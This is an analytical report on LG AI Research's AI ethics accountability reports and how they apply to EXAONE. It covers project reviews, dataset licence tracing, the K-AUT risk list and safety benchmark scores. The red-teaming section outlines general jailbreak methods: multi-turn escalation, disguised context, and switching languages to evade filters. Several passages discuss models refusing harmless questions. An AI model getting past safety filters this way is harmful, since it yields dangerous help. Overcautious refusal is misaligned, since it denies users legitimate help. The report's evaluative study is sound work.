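# LG AI Research's AI Ethics Accountability Report and Its Application to EXAONE

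## What is the report, and how has it changed since the first edition?

LG AI Research, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the South Korean conglomerate LG, publishes the LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics every year. The report describes what the laboratory did over the previous year to carry out the group's AI ethics principles. Three editions have appeared, covering 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each came out early the following year, the latest in February 2026.

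### The laboratory and its models

LG founded LG AI Research in December 2020. The laboratory works for LG affiliates in home appliances, batteries, chemicals, cosmetics and telecoms, and trains their staff in AI. Its main product is EXAONE, a family of AI models. The name is short for "expert AI for everyone", according to Myoung-Shin Kim, the laboratory's principal policy officer (Kim, 2024, in *Ethical Issues Surrounding the Future of AI in Education*).

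LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) lists the EXAONE releases, starting with EXAONE 1.0 in December 2021. That model had 300 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and worked in two languages and with both text and images. EXAONE 2.0 followed in July 2023, EXAONE 3.0 in August 2024 and EXAONE 3.5, in three sizes, in December 2024. EXAONE Deep, released in March 2025, is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. EXAONE 4.0 (July 2025) combined that ability with ordinary text generation. K-EXAONE, the latest model listed, followed in January 2026 and was built under a government programme for home-grown models. It has 236 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time, which keeps running costs down.

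With EXAONE 3.0, LG began to release its general language models as "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, within the terms of the licence. Open source normally also includes the freedom to use the software for any purpose, but LG released EXAONE 4.0 for research and later widened the licence so that schools and universities could use it free of charge. Earlier, Kim and *Inclusive AI*, LG AI Research's summary of half of the 2024 report, both called EXAONE 3.0 open source. The 2025 report usually uses the term "open-weight".

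People had downloaded EXAONE models more than 8.8 million times by December 2025, according to LG. (*Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust*, LG AI Research's blog summary of the 2025 report, attributes that whole total to one version of EXAONE 4.0, apparently by mistake.) LG cannot take back a downloaded model or see what most people do with it, so it has to do most of its checking before release.

### Five principles and the word "accountability"

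LG announced its AI Ethics Principles on 24 August 2022, as LG (2022) recorded at the time. They apply to everyone in the group who develops or uses AI. There are five:

- Humanity. LG's AI should benefit people and society and respect human rights.
- Fairness. It should treat people fairly and not discriminate on grounds such as gender, age or disability. LG undertakes to set fairness standards and review them.
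- Safety. It should work safely and robustly. LG undertakes to verify this and to keep assessing possible hazards.
- Accountability. LG undertakes to define who is responsible for what when its staff develop and use AI, and to keep the AI working as people intend.
- Transparency. LG undertakes to help customers understand how its AI works, and to manage algorithms and data by fixed standards.

None of the five principles has a threshold, a deadline or a penalty. LG said at the launch that it did not want them to become a means of regulation that would hamper researchers' autonomy. The English wording has also changed slightly. In LG AI Research's *LG Presents 'AI Ethics Principles' for Trustworthy AI Research*, LG's AI "does not violate" human rights and "predicts" potential risks; in the 2025 report, it "respects" those rights and "measures" those risks. The Korean text on LG AI Research's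 website keeps the older meaning. Its accountability section also includes a promise of verification procedures to ensure that LG's AI works as intended, which is missing from the English version in the 2025 report.

An outsider can learn little from principles this general until someone reports on what happened under them, and LG chose the report's title with that in mind. In the 2025 report, the laboratory defines accountability as acting responsibly and explaining actions and decisions openly, in addition to meeting legal obligations. In English, the title and the fourth principle both use "accountability", but Korean uses a different word for each. The principle is *chaegimseong* (책임성), ordinary responsibility for a task. The title of the Korean edition, LG AI Research's *LG AI 윤리 책무성 보고서* (2026), uses *chaengmuseong* (책무성), by which the laboratory means the ability to explain how it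 reached a decision.

LG publishes the report voluntarily. Its summary of the first edition, *"Accountability Report on AI Ethics" Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress*, stressed that LG had chosen to carry out the activities and was not responding to regulation. In LG AI Research's *Why AI Ethicists Constantly Challenge*, Kim, who co-wrote that edition, also gave a competitive reason: many companies had published AI principles since 2015, but very few had reported publicly on their performance. Her co-author Soyoung An said that writing the report had shown the laboratory which activities were still lacking. These points count in LG's favour, but a voluntary report also leaves LG free to decide which activities to describe and which figures to repeat the next year, and these choices differ between editions.

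### The outside yardsticks

LG borrows from two outside frameworks. The main one is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states adopted unanimously in November 2021. It sets out values (human rights, a flourishing environment), principles (safety, privacy, human oversight) and areas for policy action, one of which is ethical impact assessment. The other is South Korea's National Guidelines for AI Ethics of December 2020, which contain ten key requirements and three basic principles: respect for human dignity, the common good of society and fitness for purpose.

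An appendix to the 2025 report lists the articles of both documents, with page numbers beside each. A page number means only that LG considers the page relevant to the article, and the appendix does not rate how well LG meets it. Some of the matches are loose. For UNESCO's policy area on the environment, for example, LG cites the humanity and fairness principles and the pages on its risk list, safety tests and project reviews, which give no figures for energy use or emissions.

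Two laws have since taken effect alongside the voluntary standards. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Shortly before the bill passed, *글로벌 AI 규범의 변화와 대응* (Kim, 2024) described it as requiring providers to manage risks and maintain human oversight of "high-impact" systems, those that could endanger life, physical safety or basic rights. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from prohibited to minimal, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. In the 2025 report, LG cites both laws as reasons to redesign its project reviews from 2026, so part of its voluntary work is becoming preparation for legal duties.

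### Three editions

| Edition | Published | Structure | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | January 2024 | Governance, research, engagement | Comparison with UNESCO's Recommendation, the Korean guidelines and the Digital Bill of Rights |
| 2024 | February 2025 | Responsible AI; inclusive AI | Ethical review of every project, an AI agent for checking training data, cases from LG affiliates |
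| 2025 | 19 February 2026 | Responsible AI; inclusive AI; AI governance at home and abroad | Risk taxonomy, safety benchmark, AI Safety Task Force |

The 2023 report followed LG's three strategies, which were governance (the bodies and procedures for catching ethical problems), research (technical work on the weaknesses of AI models) and engagement (surveys, seminars and training for staff). LG AI Research then applied its risk review only to selected "key tasks". The research described in the report included a system that uses evidence to answer questions about scientific articles, to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as plausible fact).

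The first edition also used a third standard, South Korea's 2023 Digital Bill of Rights. In the foreword to the Ministry of Science and ICT's official commentary, *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2023), the minister presented the bill as the basic direction for the country's digital rules, including those on AI safety. The laboratory has since dropped this standard. In the English statement of reporting principles for 2025, it names only the UNESCO Recommendation and the 2020 guidelines, and the index lists only those two.

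LG released the 2024 report alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. The report grouped the earlier themes of governance, research and engagement under "responsible AI" and added a second part, "inclusive AI", covering the release of models, free AI education and international partnerships. Kim had already used this division in an October 2024 talk, where she put the move from declaring principles to implementing and reporting on them under responsible AI, and open access and AI literacy under inclusive AI.

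The second heading is broad. Releasing EXAONE gives researchers and students a capable model for free, and it also promotes EXAONE. By the 2025 report, the inclusive half contained K-EXAONE's scores in mathematics and coding and its place in an international ranking. LG justifies this by saying that ethical accountability for a model starts with openly verified performance. Reporting performance honestly is part of being accountable, but a mathematics score doesn't measure fairness or safety.

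The change in coverage mattered more. After a two-year pilot, the laboratory extended its ethical review to all of its projects in 2024, according to LG AI Research's *Responsible AI*, the other half of its summary. This let LG publish totals for the year as well as examples it chose. It also conceded that some of the problems it had found were still unresolved. The same edition introduced an AI agent that grades the legal risk of training data, the forerunner of the EXAONE Nexus system in the 2025 report. It also included cases from LG Electronics and the telecom company LG Uplus, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'*.

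The third edition appeared during another summit, in New Delhi, where the laboratory was presenting its work on trustworthy AI (LG AI Research's *A New Benchmark for Trust at the India AI Summit*). The edition's main theme is safety. LG added K-AUT, its own list of 226 AI risks, and KGC-SAFETY, a test based on that list. A new third part covers the laboratory's appearances at international forums and Korean policy meetings, and its work on AI ethics certification.

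The 2025 report covers January to December 2025, with selected material from 2024 and 2026. The 2026 material includes K-EXAONE, so the safety score that LG lists among its achievements "throughout 2025" is for a model it released after the year ended.

### Who decides what

LG's ethics bodies have changed as well. When LG announced the principles in August 2022, its only ethics body was an AI Ethical Inspection Task Force inside the laboratory, which trained staff and looked for ethical problems in research. LG planned to add an AI Ethics Working Group, with members from ten affiliates, at the end of that year.

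LG's *'유네스코 AI 윤리 글로벌 포럼'에 국내 기업 유일 참가* (2024) lists five AI ethics groups and their duties as of February 2024. An AI Ethics Committee brought together experts in technology, law and policy from inside and outside the company. An AI Ethics Secretariat did the practical work. A Red Team looked for bias and errors in models and for weak points in systems. Staff could volunteer for an AI ethics research and activity group. The Working Group met every quarter to share issues across the affiliates and write guidelines for particular fields of AI.

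In the 2025 report, the AI Ethics Committee is the highest decision-making body. It sets the strategic direction and reviews ethical issues, making the final decision on them. Below it, the AI Ethics Office runs the project reviews, follows AI policy abroad, organises ethics education and coordinates with the rest of the group. This office is probably the former Secretariat under another English name. The AI Safety Task Force, new in 2025, does the technical work of improving the safety of EXAONE and the ChatEXAONE service, maintaining the risk list and building guardrails (the filters and checks around a model). Its members come from ethics, policy, model research and service planning. An Advocacy Network of staff helps plan seminars and suggests policy improvements.

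The Working Group still meets quarterly at group level and has a consultative role. The organisation chart also shows an AI Council made up of the affiliates' technology or digital chiefs, but does not describe its duties.

Unlike in early 2024, the Red Team is not a separate body in the 2025 chart, though internal teams and outside specialist firms still attack the models to find weaknesses. The chart also lists only "Internal Executives" beside the committee's name, whereas LG said in 2024 that the committee had outside experts. A chart label is weak evidence, and LG may still consult outsiders informally. But if the label is accurate, only LG's own executives, who also have an interest in releasing EXAONE, now have the final say on ethical questions. The 2025 report doesn't explain the change or describe any case the committee decided, so readers cannot tell whether the committee has ever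 stopped or altered a project.

### What staff said in 2023 and 2024

The staff surveys offer a view from below, at least for two years. LG surveyed all members of the laboratory in 2023 and again in 2024. In the first survey, the most common reason they gave for following AI ethics was social responsibility, with preventing losses second. LG AI Research published these average ratings:

| Question | 2023 | 2024 |
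|---|---|---|
| Need for AI ethics | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Own practice of the principles | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| The laboratory's practice of the principles | 3.8 | 4.2 |

LG's summary doesn't give the scale for these figures. They look like ratings out of five, which would leave the answer that scored 4.6 little room to rise.

LG interprets the improvement as a sign that its project reviews, its seminars and the report itself are having a tangible effect. They may be, but all of these were running at once, with no comparison group, and employees were rating themselves and their employer. The summary also omits response rates, so it is hard to know how meaningful a rise of 0.2 is. The evidence for a gap between belief and practice is stronger because staff acknowledged it in both years, rating the need for AI ethics higher than their own or the laboratory's practice of it.

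Because of that gap, LG replaced the survey in 2025 with group interviews of nine people about the causes, so there is no 2025 figure to compare with the other two. LG now plans a full survey only in even-numbered years, and the next figure is due from the 2026 survey.

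## How does LG review its AI projects and training data, and what has it found?

LG puts its principles into daily practice mainly through the AI Ethical Impact Assessment, an internal review of each AI project for ethical and legal risks. It also uses an AI agent, EXAONE Nexus, to trace where training datasets came from and assess their legal risk. Readers can at least partly check the figures that both produce.

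### From selected projects to every project

LG piloted the review on selected projects in 2022 and 2023. LG AI Research then called it the AI Risk Management Process, and it had three steps. First, experts from different fields looked for possible ethical issues in a project. LG then ranked the issues by how risky they were and how hard they would be to resolve. The last step was to check that the team had dealt with them and to document the result. One pilot case in the 2023 report was a project to make customer consultations more efficient.

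In 2024, LG extended the review to every project and made it mandatory, Asia Business Daily reported. The review now has five stages, from planning to completion.

The following invented example uses LG's review stages. Suppose a team is adapting EXAONE to help customer-service staff answer questions about home appliances. The team plans to train the model on old chat transcripts and a public dataset of repair manuals.

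1. **Project survey.** The team answers questions that give a first idea of how risky the project is. Myoung-Shin Kim showed some of these questions in her October 2024 talk. They ask whether the project could have high-risk uses, whether the data include legally sensitive information such as health records, whether the data represent different groups and regions, and whether users could harm people with the system. Here the team would report that the transcripts contain names and addresses.
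2. **Risk identification.** The team describes what could go wrong with the data, the model, the system and the people affected. Older customers may prefer to phone, for example, so the chats would contain few of their questions and the assistant might answer them badly. The manuals may be under copyright. Nobody may be responsible for correcting a dangerous repair tip after launch.
3. **Mitigation.** The team proposes a remedy for each risk, such as adding transcripts of phone calls, removing personal details, checking the rights to the manuals and putting someone in charge of corrections.
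4. **Priority, owner and deadline.** Each remedy gets a priority of P0 (highest), P1 (high), P2 (mid to long term) or P3 (optional), along with a person responsible and a date. The copyright check might be P0, because it has to happen before training. The phone transcripts might be P2.
5. **Verification.** When the project ends, LG records each remedy as "implemented" or "not implemented" and files the documentation. If the phone transcripts are still waiting for the next version, they count as not implemented.

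The last stage is less demanding than the English edition's description of it as formal verification suggests. In the Korean edition, LG AI Research's *2025 LG AI 윤리 책무성 보고서* (2026), it is only a check on whether the team has finished. The check has two possible answers, so it can't record a partial fix. Neither edition's account of the stages explains who examines the evidence or whether the team's own statement is enough.

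### What the reviews found

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects reviewed | Over 70 | About 60 |
| Risks identified | 229 | 219 |
| Share of risks about data | 46% | 60% |
| Implementation rate | 80.97% | 82.19% |

The number of risks found per project rose from about three to nearly four. The projects may have been riskier or teams may have looked harder, but the totals don't show which.

Data was the largest risk category in both years, but the main concerns within it changed. In 2024, according to LG AI Research's *Responsible AI*, teams mostly discussed copyright and the privacy of sensitive data. In 2025, the most common problem was unrepresentative data, at 19% of all risks. The next most common data problems were copyright and poor management of data preparation, at 13% each.

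A change in the mix of projects may explain part of the rise in the data share. Slides LG presented in December 2024 break down that year's risks by type of project. Data accounted for 36% of the risks in basic research, 43% in applied research, 69% in development projects and 45% in joint development with a partner. A year with more development work would therefore have a higher data share even if nothing else changed. The 2025 report does not include this breakdown.

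Uncertainty over who is responsible for building, releasing and maintaining a model also rose, from 8% to 14% of risks, which LG AI Research links to its growing number of outside partnerships. The other recurring problems in 2025 were open-source licences (8%), teams that had not clearly defined their end users (8%) and models whose workings were hard to explain (5%). One computer-vision researcher said that having to define the end user reminded them that the system's users were ultimately ordinary citizens.

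LG gives the results for 2025 only as percentages, so the counts in this table are derived. They are the whole numbers that fit both the category shares and the implementation rates.

| Category | Share of risks | Risks (derived) | Implemented (derived) | Open (derived) | Implementation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 60% | 131 | 112 | 19 | 85.5% |
| System | 18% | 40 | 31 | 9 | 77.5% |
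| Model | 13% | 28 | 23 | 5 | 82.14% |
| Stakeholders | 9% | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| All | 100% | 219 | 180 | 39 | 82.19% |

The 2024 rate of 80.97% is harder to explain because no whole number of risks out of 229 produces it (185 would be 80.79% and 186 would be 81.22%). LG may have used a different total (183 out of 226 would fit), or someone may have swapped two digits of 80.79. Either way, the improvement LG reports is small, at 1.22 percentage points, or fewer than three risks out of 219.

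LG also does not break down its 82% implementation rate by priority, so the 39 open risks could all be optional items or could include some of the most urgent. The rate does not measure whether a remedy worked, either. In the invented example, adding phone transcripts would count as a success even if the assistant still answered older customers badly. Some of the real remedies are vague, such as defining roles, forming strategic partnerships and holding regular progress meetings to settle unclear responsibilities.

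LG says that most of the open items belong to postponed or carried-over projects, or that it plans to address them in follow-up work. In the English edition, LG promises that links to future projects will "ensure" that the work continues. The Korean wording is weaker, and says only that the links are there so that later projects can discuss carrying out the remedies. LG does not report what happened to the risks left open in 2024, which would be the simplest test of this arrangement.

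LG also does not say how many projects it rejected, delayed or redesigned after a review. The AI Ethics Committee presumably makes such decisions. The Korean organisation chart lists outside advisers on the committee as well as the internal executives named in the English version, so LG's executives may not be deciding alone.

### What staff thought, and LG's plan for 2026

In March and April 2025, LG interviewed nine employees from research and development, service planning and leadership instead of running its usual survey. For questions about the assessment, it also invited researchers who had taken their own projects through it.

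Most found it useful. One called it a kind of "insurance" against legal and ethical problems that a team can easily miss when thinking about a commercial product. Others said the questions had made them think about bias in their data or the effects on society, which they had not considered while working on performance.

Researchers mainly complained that some questions could be read in several ways, and they hesitated over the answers. They asked for examples, fewer repeated questions and a place to explain their answers. One employee hoped the assessment would become a practical tool and not "just a formality to complete".

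Staff also asked whether LG was setting itself stricter standards than the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act require, and wanted rules they could follow without undue burden. That is reasonable for busy researchers to want, but a voluntary review that requires no more than the law adds little to it. Nine people chosen by their employer can't show how widespread these views are. Still, LG published the criticism as well as the praise, and the criticism is specific enough to act on.

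In response, LG will split the assessment into two tracks from 2026. High-risk or high-impact projects will get a stricter review that follows the two laws more closely, while general research and simple feature improvements will get a shorter one. Staff had proposed something similar.

This should save time on minor projects, but it makes the initial sorting much more important, and LG has not published the criteria. A sorting mistake would be easiest to make with training data. Some interviewees said that risks are easier to spot while a team is collecting data, but at that point many projects still look like general research. A short review could then miss a problem that becomes expensive to fix once the model is part of a product.

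There is no clear public sign yet that the two-track system has started. *LG AI연구원, AI 학습 데이터 저작권 분석 기술로 국가지식재산위원장상* (황, 2026) reported in November that the EXAONE Nexus check had become compulsory for every model LG AI Research develops, but did not mention the two tracks. The next accountability report, due in early 2027 if LG keeps to its usual timetable, should show whether LG has carried out the plan.

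### How EXAONE Nexus checks a dataset

A project team can't settle most copyright questions by reading the licence on a dataset's web page. Many datasets combine other datasets, websites and AI-generated text. Whoever compiles one can attach a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, to material whose owners never agreed to it.

Nexus is meant to trace all of a dataset's sources. A user gives it the dataset's web address, and it follows links from that page to licence texts, technical documents and research papers. From these it extracts the names of the dataset's sources and of any tools used to make it. It then repeats the search for each source, and for that source's own sources, until it finds no more. The result is a tree with the user's dataset at the top. The tree also includes AI models, because some models' terms of use forbid people to train competing models on their output.

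Nexus then scores each item on the map from 1 to 5 on up to 18 criteria. These include whether the licence allows commercial use and modification, whether the data contain personal information, how the collector obtained them and whether anyone has gone to court over them. The dataset's score on each criterion is the lowest score of any item on its map. A formula turns these scores into one of seven grades, from A-1 (safest) to C-2 (riskiest). Broadly, LG considers A-grade data suitable for commercial use and B-grade data suitable for internal research, and advises against any use of C-grade data.

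Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) explained in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, LG's research paper on the system, that a dataset can look safe by itself and still inherit a problem from its sources. In their example, a dataset with no personal information and a licence that allows commercial use with attribution would get an A-2 on its own. If one of its sources contains personal information and bars commercial use, the overall grade will probably be worse.

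Taking the lowest score is cautious, but it means one bad source has the same effect whether it supplied 1% of the dataset or nearly all of it. The published scoring guide also lacks the rules for two criteria, so an outsider can't use it to reproduce those scores. The entry on the duty to notify people that their data is in use repeats the rules on who owns a model's output, and the entry on territorial limits describes limits on how long a service may run.

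### What Nexus found, and how accurate it is

LG's best-known result is that most datasets with seemingly permissive licences are not safe to use commercially. Nexus traced the sources of 2,852 datasets whose own licence terms appeared to allow commercial use, and classified only 605 (21.2%) as usable for commercial AI training.

The sample came from 3,612 datasets. These were the 3,000 most downloaded in September 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, and 612 from an earlier academic collection. Tracing them led to 17,429 separate items, including the original datasets. Nexus found licence terms for only 8,072 of these items, mainly because the rest had none available online.

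The chains were usually short, averaging 2.22 links among datasets with at least one identifiable source, though the longest had 16. In its 2025 report, LG describes "numerous cases" of more than 16 rounds of redistribution. This seems inconsistent with the paper's maximum of 16, although LG may have found longer chains since.

To test the agent, the researchers randomly sampled 216 of the 1,000 most downloaded datasets in June 2024. Five legal experts, each with at least 31 hours of training in such tasks, searched for the sources and licence terms and agreed on a correct answer for each dataset. The researchers compared these answers with those from Nexus, two commercial AI services, and five lawyers who had at least 20 hours of training and divided the datasets among themselves.

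Accuracy here is the number of items that appear in both the answer and the key, divided by the number that appear in either. If a dataset has four sources and an answer lists three of them plus one wrong one, the score is three out of five, or 60%.

| | Finding sources | Finding licence terms | Time per dataset | Cost per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus | 81.04% | 95.83% | 53.1 seconds | $0.29 |
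| Lawyers | 64.19% | 87.73% | 2,418 seconds | $207 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 25.00% | 39.81% | Not given | Not given |
| Perplexity Pro | 28.24% | 22.22% | Not given | Not given |

This is good evidence that Nexus finds documents faster than a lawyer, and usually better. Its cost advantage is less certain, because the $0.29 covers only computer rental, not development or any later check by a lawyer. The comparisons with the two commercial services are out of date, because they used versions from September 2024. 황 reported in 2026 that Nexus was 26% more accurate than legal experts, which is apparently the same result, since 81% is about 26% higher than 64%.

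The test measured how well Nexus finds sources, which is only the first part of its job, but not whether it gives datasets the right grade. In its 2025 report, LG nevertheless presents the 17-point lead over lawyers as "more precise risk detection". The figure of 605 usable datasets depends on both the grading and a chain of searches in which, as the paper acknowledges, one mistake can lead to others. A missed source can make a dataset look safer than it is, and a wrongly added one can make it look riskier, so the true number could be higher or lower.

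The law is uncertain too. According to the scoring guide, American fair use and the Japanese and European exceptions for text and data mining may permit some uses that a licence doesn't clearly cover. The 605 are therefore the datasets LG considers low-risk, and a court could disagree about many of the others.

Outside research supports the general warning, though it doesn't confirm the exact figure. For *The Data Provenance Initiative*, the source of LG's 612 extra datasets, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) checked licences by hand and reassigned between 46% and 65% of the licences, depending on the website that listed the dataset. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed licence types from datasets through models to finished applications and found that the conditions a dataset's owner sets tend to disappear along the way. Permissive licences stayed the same throughout in 95.1% of cases,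 but every type of licence that imposes obligations did so in less than 7%.

### What this means for EXAONE's own data

LG's Nexus agent does the first search, and human lawyers make the final judgement and take responsibility for it. According to 황, by November 2026 LG was working with about 40 lawyers from large firms in South Korea and abroad and had published risk results for more than 20,000 open datasets. *About NEXUS*, LG AI Research's guide to the public database, says that lawyers check all the findings but that the laboratory can't guarantee complete accuracy. It doesn't say how thorough these checks are or how often a lawyer changes a grade.

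The database lets anyone look up the risks that LG sees in other people's datasets, but LG discloses much less about its own models. In its press release for K-EXAONE, reposted as *LG Rolls outs 'K-EXAONE'*, LG said that it had screened all of the model's training data for copyright and compliance problems. The 2025 report doesn't give the share of EXAONE's training data that passed.

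## How does LG define and test risk in the EXAONE models?

A model trained on carefully screened data can still help someone commit a crime or insult a minority, so LG also checks what EXAONE writes. Its testers attack the models using the 226 risks listed in K-AUT (the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy), which is also the basis of LG's benchmark, KGC-SAFETY. K-EXAONE scored 96.1% on that benchmark, but LG reports that it scored only 60.9 out of 100 on a test that outsiders wrote.

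### The 226 risks

K-AUT has four domains. The examples here come from the 2025 report and from LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026).

| Domain | Risks | Examples | Basis for LG's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal human values | 55 | Encouraging self-harm, violating privacy | UN declarations and human rights covenants |
| Social safety | 75 | Spreading misinformation, helping with crimes | Academic research, international guidelines, national laws |
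| Korean sensitivity | 60 | Distorting history, inter-Korean relations | The constitution, Korean statutes, established historical scholarship |
| Future risk | 36 | Loss of control over AI, manipulation of digital identities | Forecasts and ethical principles from international bodies |

LG wrote five criteria for each risk, or 1,130 in all. An answer that breaks any one of the five counts as inappropriate.

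In the technical report, LG gives discrimination against North Korean defectors as an example. An answer breaks one of the criteria if it denies or distorts defectors' legal status, because they are South Korean citizens with the same constitutional rights as everyone else. The sample question assumes that defectors were never citizens and asks how the law should classify them. A model would fail if it answered the question without first correcting that assumption.

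The rule is strict, but it counts every inappropriate answer equally, whether that answer is a slightly prejudiced phrase or usable instructions for a serious crime.

### Local risks and contested politics

LG argues that the Korean domain is needed because existing risk lists are mostly Western and miss what is sensitive in Korea. The defector question supports this, since recognizing the problem with the question requires some knowledge of Korean law. Other Korean developers have reached a similar view. The *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) from the telecom company KT also describes a risk taxonomy tailored to Korea. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a separate benchmark, tests for Korean cultural risks using images as well as text.

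Experiments also suggest that language and local context change how safely a model behaves, though researchers disagree about the direction. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team from the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested 14 models on the same harmful requests in English and Korean, with American or Korean institutions in them. Most models gave less harmful answers in Korean. It reports that *KSAFE-MM* and another project, CAGE, found that attacks adapted to Korean culture worked better than generic or directly translated ones. The methods differ, which may explain the conflict. Either way, a developer can't assume that a score on an English test will hold in Korea.

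Koreans disagree about some of these subjects, which is the harder problem. LG's examples of Korean sensitivity include conflicts between genders and generations, and propaganda that violates the National Security Act. That law makes it a crime to praise or promote North Korea in ways that endanger the state, and UN human rights bodies have repeatedly urged South Korea to repeal or narrow that provision. K-AUT's domains can conflict, because the UN standards behind "universal human values" protect some speech that the National Security Act, which LG includes under "Korean sensitivity", restricts.

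Historical scholarship can establish whether an event happened, but not what South Korea should do about North Korea or the US alliance. A cautious grader might mark an answer that sets out the case against the alliance as inappropriate, even though it is ordinary political argument. A model that learned to avoid such subjects would look safer on the test but be less useful to voters.

LG designed the Korean domain so that developers elsewhere could replace it with risks from their own countries. This is practical, but if national law partly determines what counts as a safe answer, the result depends on how much criticism that law allows.

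### From red teaming to training

LG's internal and outside testers both work from K-AUT. In some attacks, they build up to a harmful request over a long conversation, hide its purpose in a harmless-looking context, or switch languages and character sets to get past filters. They have run these attacks in the six languages that K-EXAONE supports: Korean, English, Spanish, German, Japanese and Vietnamese.

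If testers discover a type of risk that is missing from K-AUT, LG adds it. LG also uses the failures testers find as training material for EXAONE. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, such as refusing a dangerous request. In preference optimisation, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers to the same question, and becomes more likely to give the better kind.

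LG used a group version of preference optimisation for K-EXAONE. The model writes several answers to each question, and fixed rules and an AI grader with a scoring guide then rate them. LG rescales the ratings into scores, with +1 for the best answer and −1 for the worst. For example, ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 10 would become −1, −0.5, 0 and +1. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. LG applied this stage to safety together with conversation, following instructions, tool use and creative writing.

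This cycle is sensible because it directs training at weaknesses that testers have found. But in the 2025 report, LG gives no figures for how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded, or how many still worked after retraining, so the main evidence that the cycle works is the benchmark.

### The KGC-SAFETY results

KGC-SAFETY has 2,260 items, which works out to exactly ten for each risk, though the 2025 report describes "a minimum of 10". Four of the ten are plain questions, two are adversarial, two are conversations with several turns, and two test other languages. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, compares each answer with LG's criteria and marks it as safe or unsafe. The score is the percentage of safe answers.

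| Model | All | Universal human values | Social safety | Korean sensitivity | Future risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 92.5 | 94.6 | 96.9 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 66.2 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 54.7 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 58.0 | 63.6 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 46.7 |

The first four rows match the safety comparison in the 2025 report, and the last comes from the technical report. EXAONE 4.0 32B, LG's main open-weight model for the second half of 2025, gave unsafe answers to about 950 of the 2,260 items. LG left it out of the safety comparison, although its score appears in a general performance chart later in the 2025 report. According to a note, the comparison covers only leading open-weight models of similar size, and EXAONE 4.0 is much smaller than the others. But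 its score would still be useful to anyone running the model, which people downloaded more than 500,000 times in its first two weeks.

K-EXAONE leads gpt-oss-120b by about 80 items, nearly 50 of them in the Korean domain. The two models tie on social safety. This pattern could mean that K-EXAONE handles Korean subjects better, or that it has learned LG's particular view of them.

The 96.1% score applies only when K-EXAONE reasons in written steps before answering. Users can turn this off to get faster replies, but the score then falls to 88.4%, which means about three times as many unsafe answers. LG published the lower figure in the technical report but not in the 2025 report's safety comparison.

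### What the score supports

LG AI Research's 2025 report presents these results under the heading "Independent Validation", but they are not independent in the usual sense. LG wrote the taxonomy, used it to guide the red teaming that produced EXAONE's safety training data, and built and ran the test based on it. Only the grader came from outside LG, and LG chose it and gave it criteria.

A developer's own test can still show where a model is weak and whether a new version is better. But K-EXAONE was trained on the risks the test covers, and as far as is known, its rivals were not trained on LG's version of them. LG's description of the benchmark also doesn't explain how the company kept the test items, or close variants, out of the training data. The technical report labels KGC-SAFETY "in-house" and includes one sample question, which is too little for outsiders to repeat the test.

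LG ran one test that it hadn't written, WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts, many of which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. K-EXAONE scored 89.9%, compared with 62.8% for EXAONE 4.0, which is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond LG's own questions. However, gpt-oss-120b, which K-EXAONE had beaten on KGC-SAFETY, scored 98.2%, so K-EXAONE gave more than five times as many unsafe answers as gpt-oss-120b did.

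The automated grader adds uncertainty, especially in the Korean domain. Lee and colleagues compared 24 possible AI graders with human experts before choosing a panel of three. For the panel that agreed best with people on the original English prompts, the F1 score, a measure of agreement on which answers were harmful, fell from 0.88 to 0.75 on the versions in Korean about Korea (1 is perfect). LG's written criteria should make grading easier, but LG published no comparison between its grader and human judgements for KGC-SAFETY. Grading errors probably can't explain a gap of 30 points between models, but they might explain the 3.6-point gap between K-EXAONE and gpt-oss-120b.

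The results also don't show how often K-EXAONE refuses harmless questions. KGC-SAFETY counts safe answers, so a model that refused everything would probably score close to 100%. LG suggests in the technical report that K-EXAONE became safer without losing much performance on general tasks, but the general tests cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and professional knowledge. They are unlikely to show whether the model refuses to discuss Korean history or explain how a common fraud works.

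To measure unnecessary refusals, Lee and colleagues paired each of their 1,235 harmful prompts with a similarly worded harmless one and counted how often models refused the harmless version. Models sometimes refused these about twice as often in Korean as in English. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom, another Korean developer, included harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones in its training data and screened the model answers it trained on for unnecessary refusals. LG could add a similarly worded harmless prompt for each KGC-SAFETY item and publish scores for both sets.

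### EXAONE models released later in 2026

In April, LG released EXAONE 4.5, its first open-weight model that can read images as well as text. The *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists safety among the aims of preference optimisation, but none of its ten benchmark categories tests safety. The model builds on EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 58.0% on KGC-SAFETY. The extra training may have made EXAONE 4.5 much safer, but image input also gives attackers another way to target it.

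The gap matters because government ministries have already chosen the model for public work. LG AI Research announced in July that the Ministry of the Interior and Safety had chosen EXAONE 4.5 for a system that will analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day, and that the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety had adopted it to help review new drugs.

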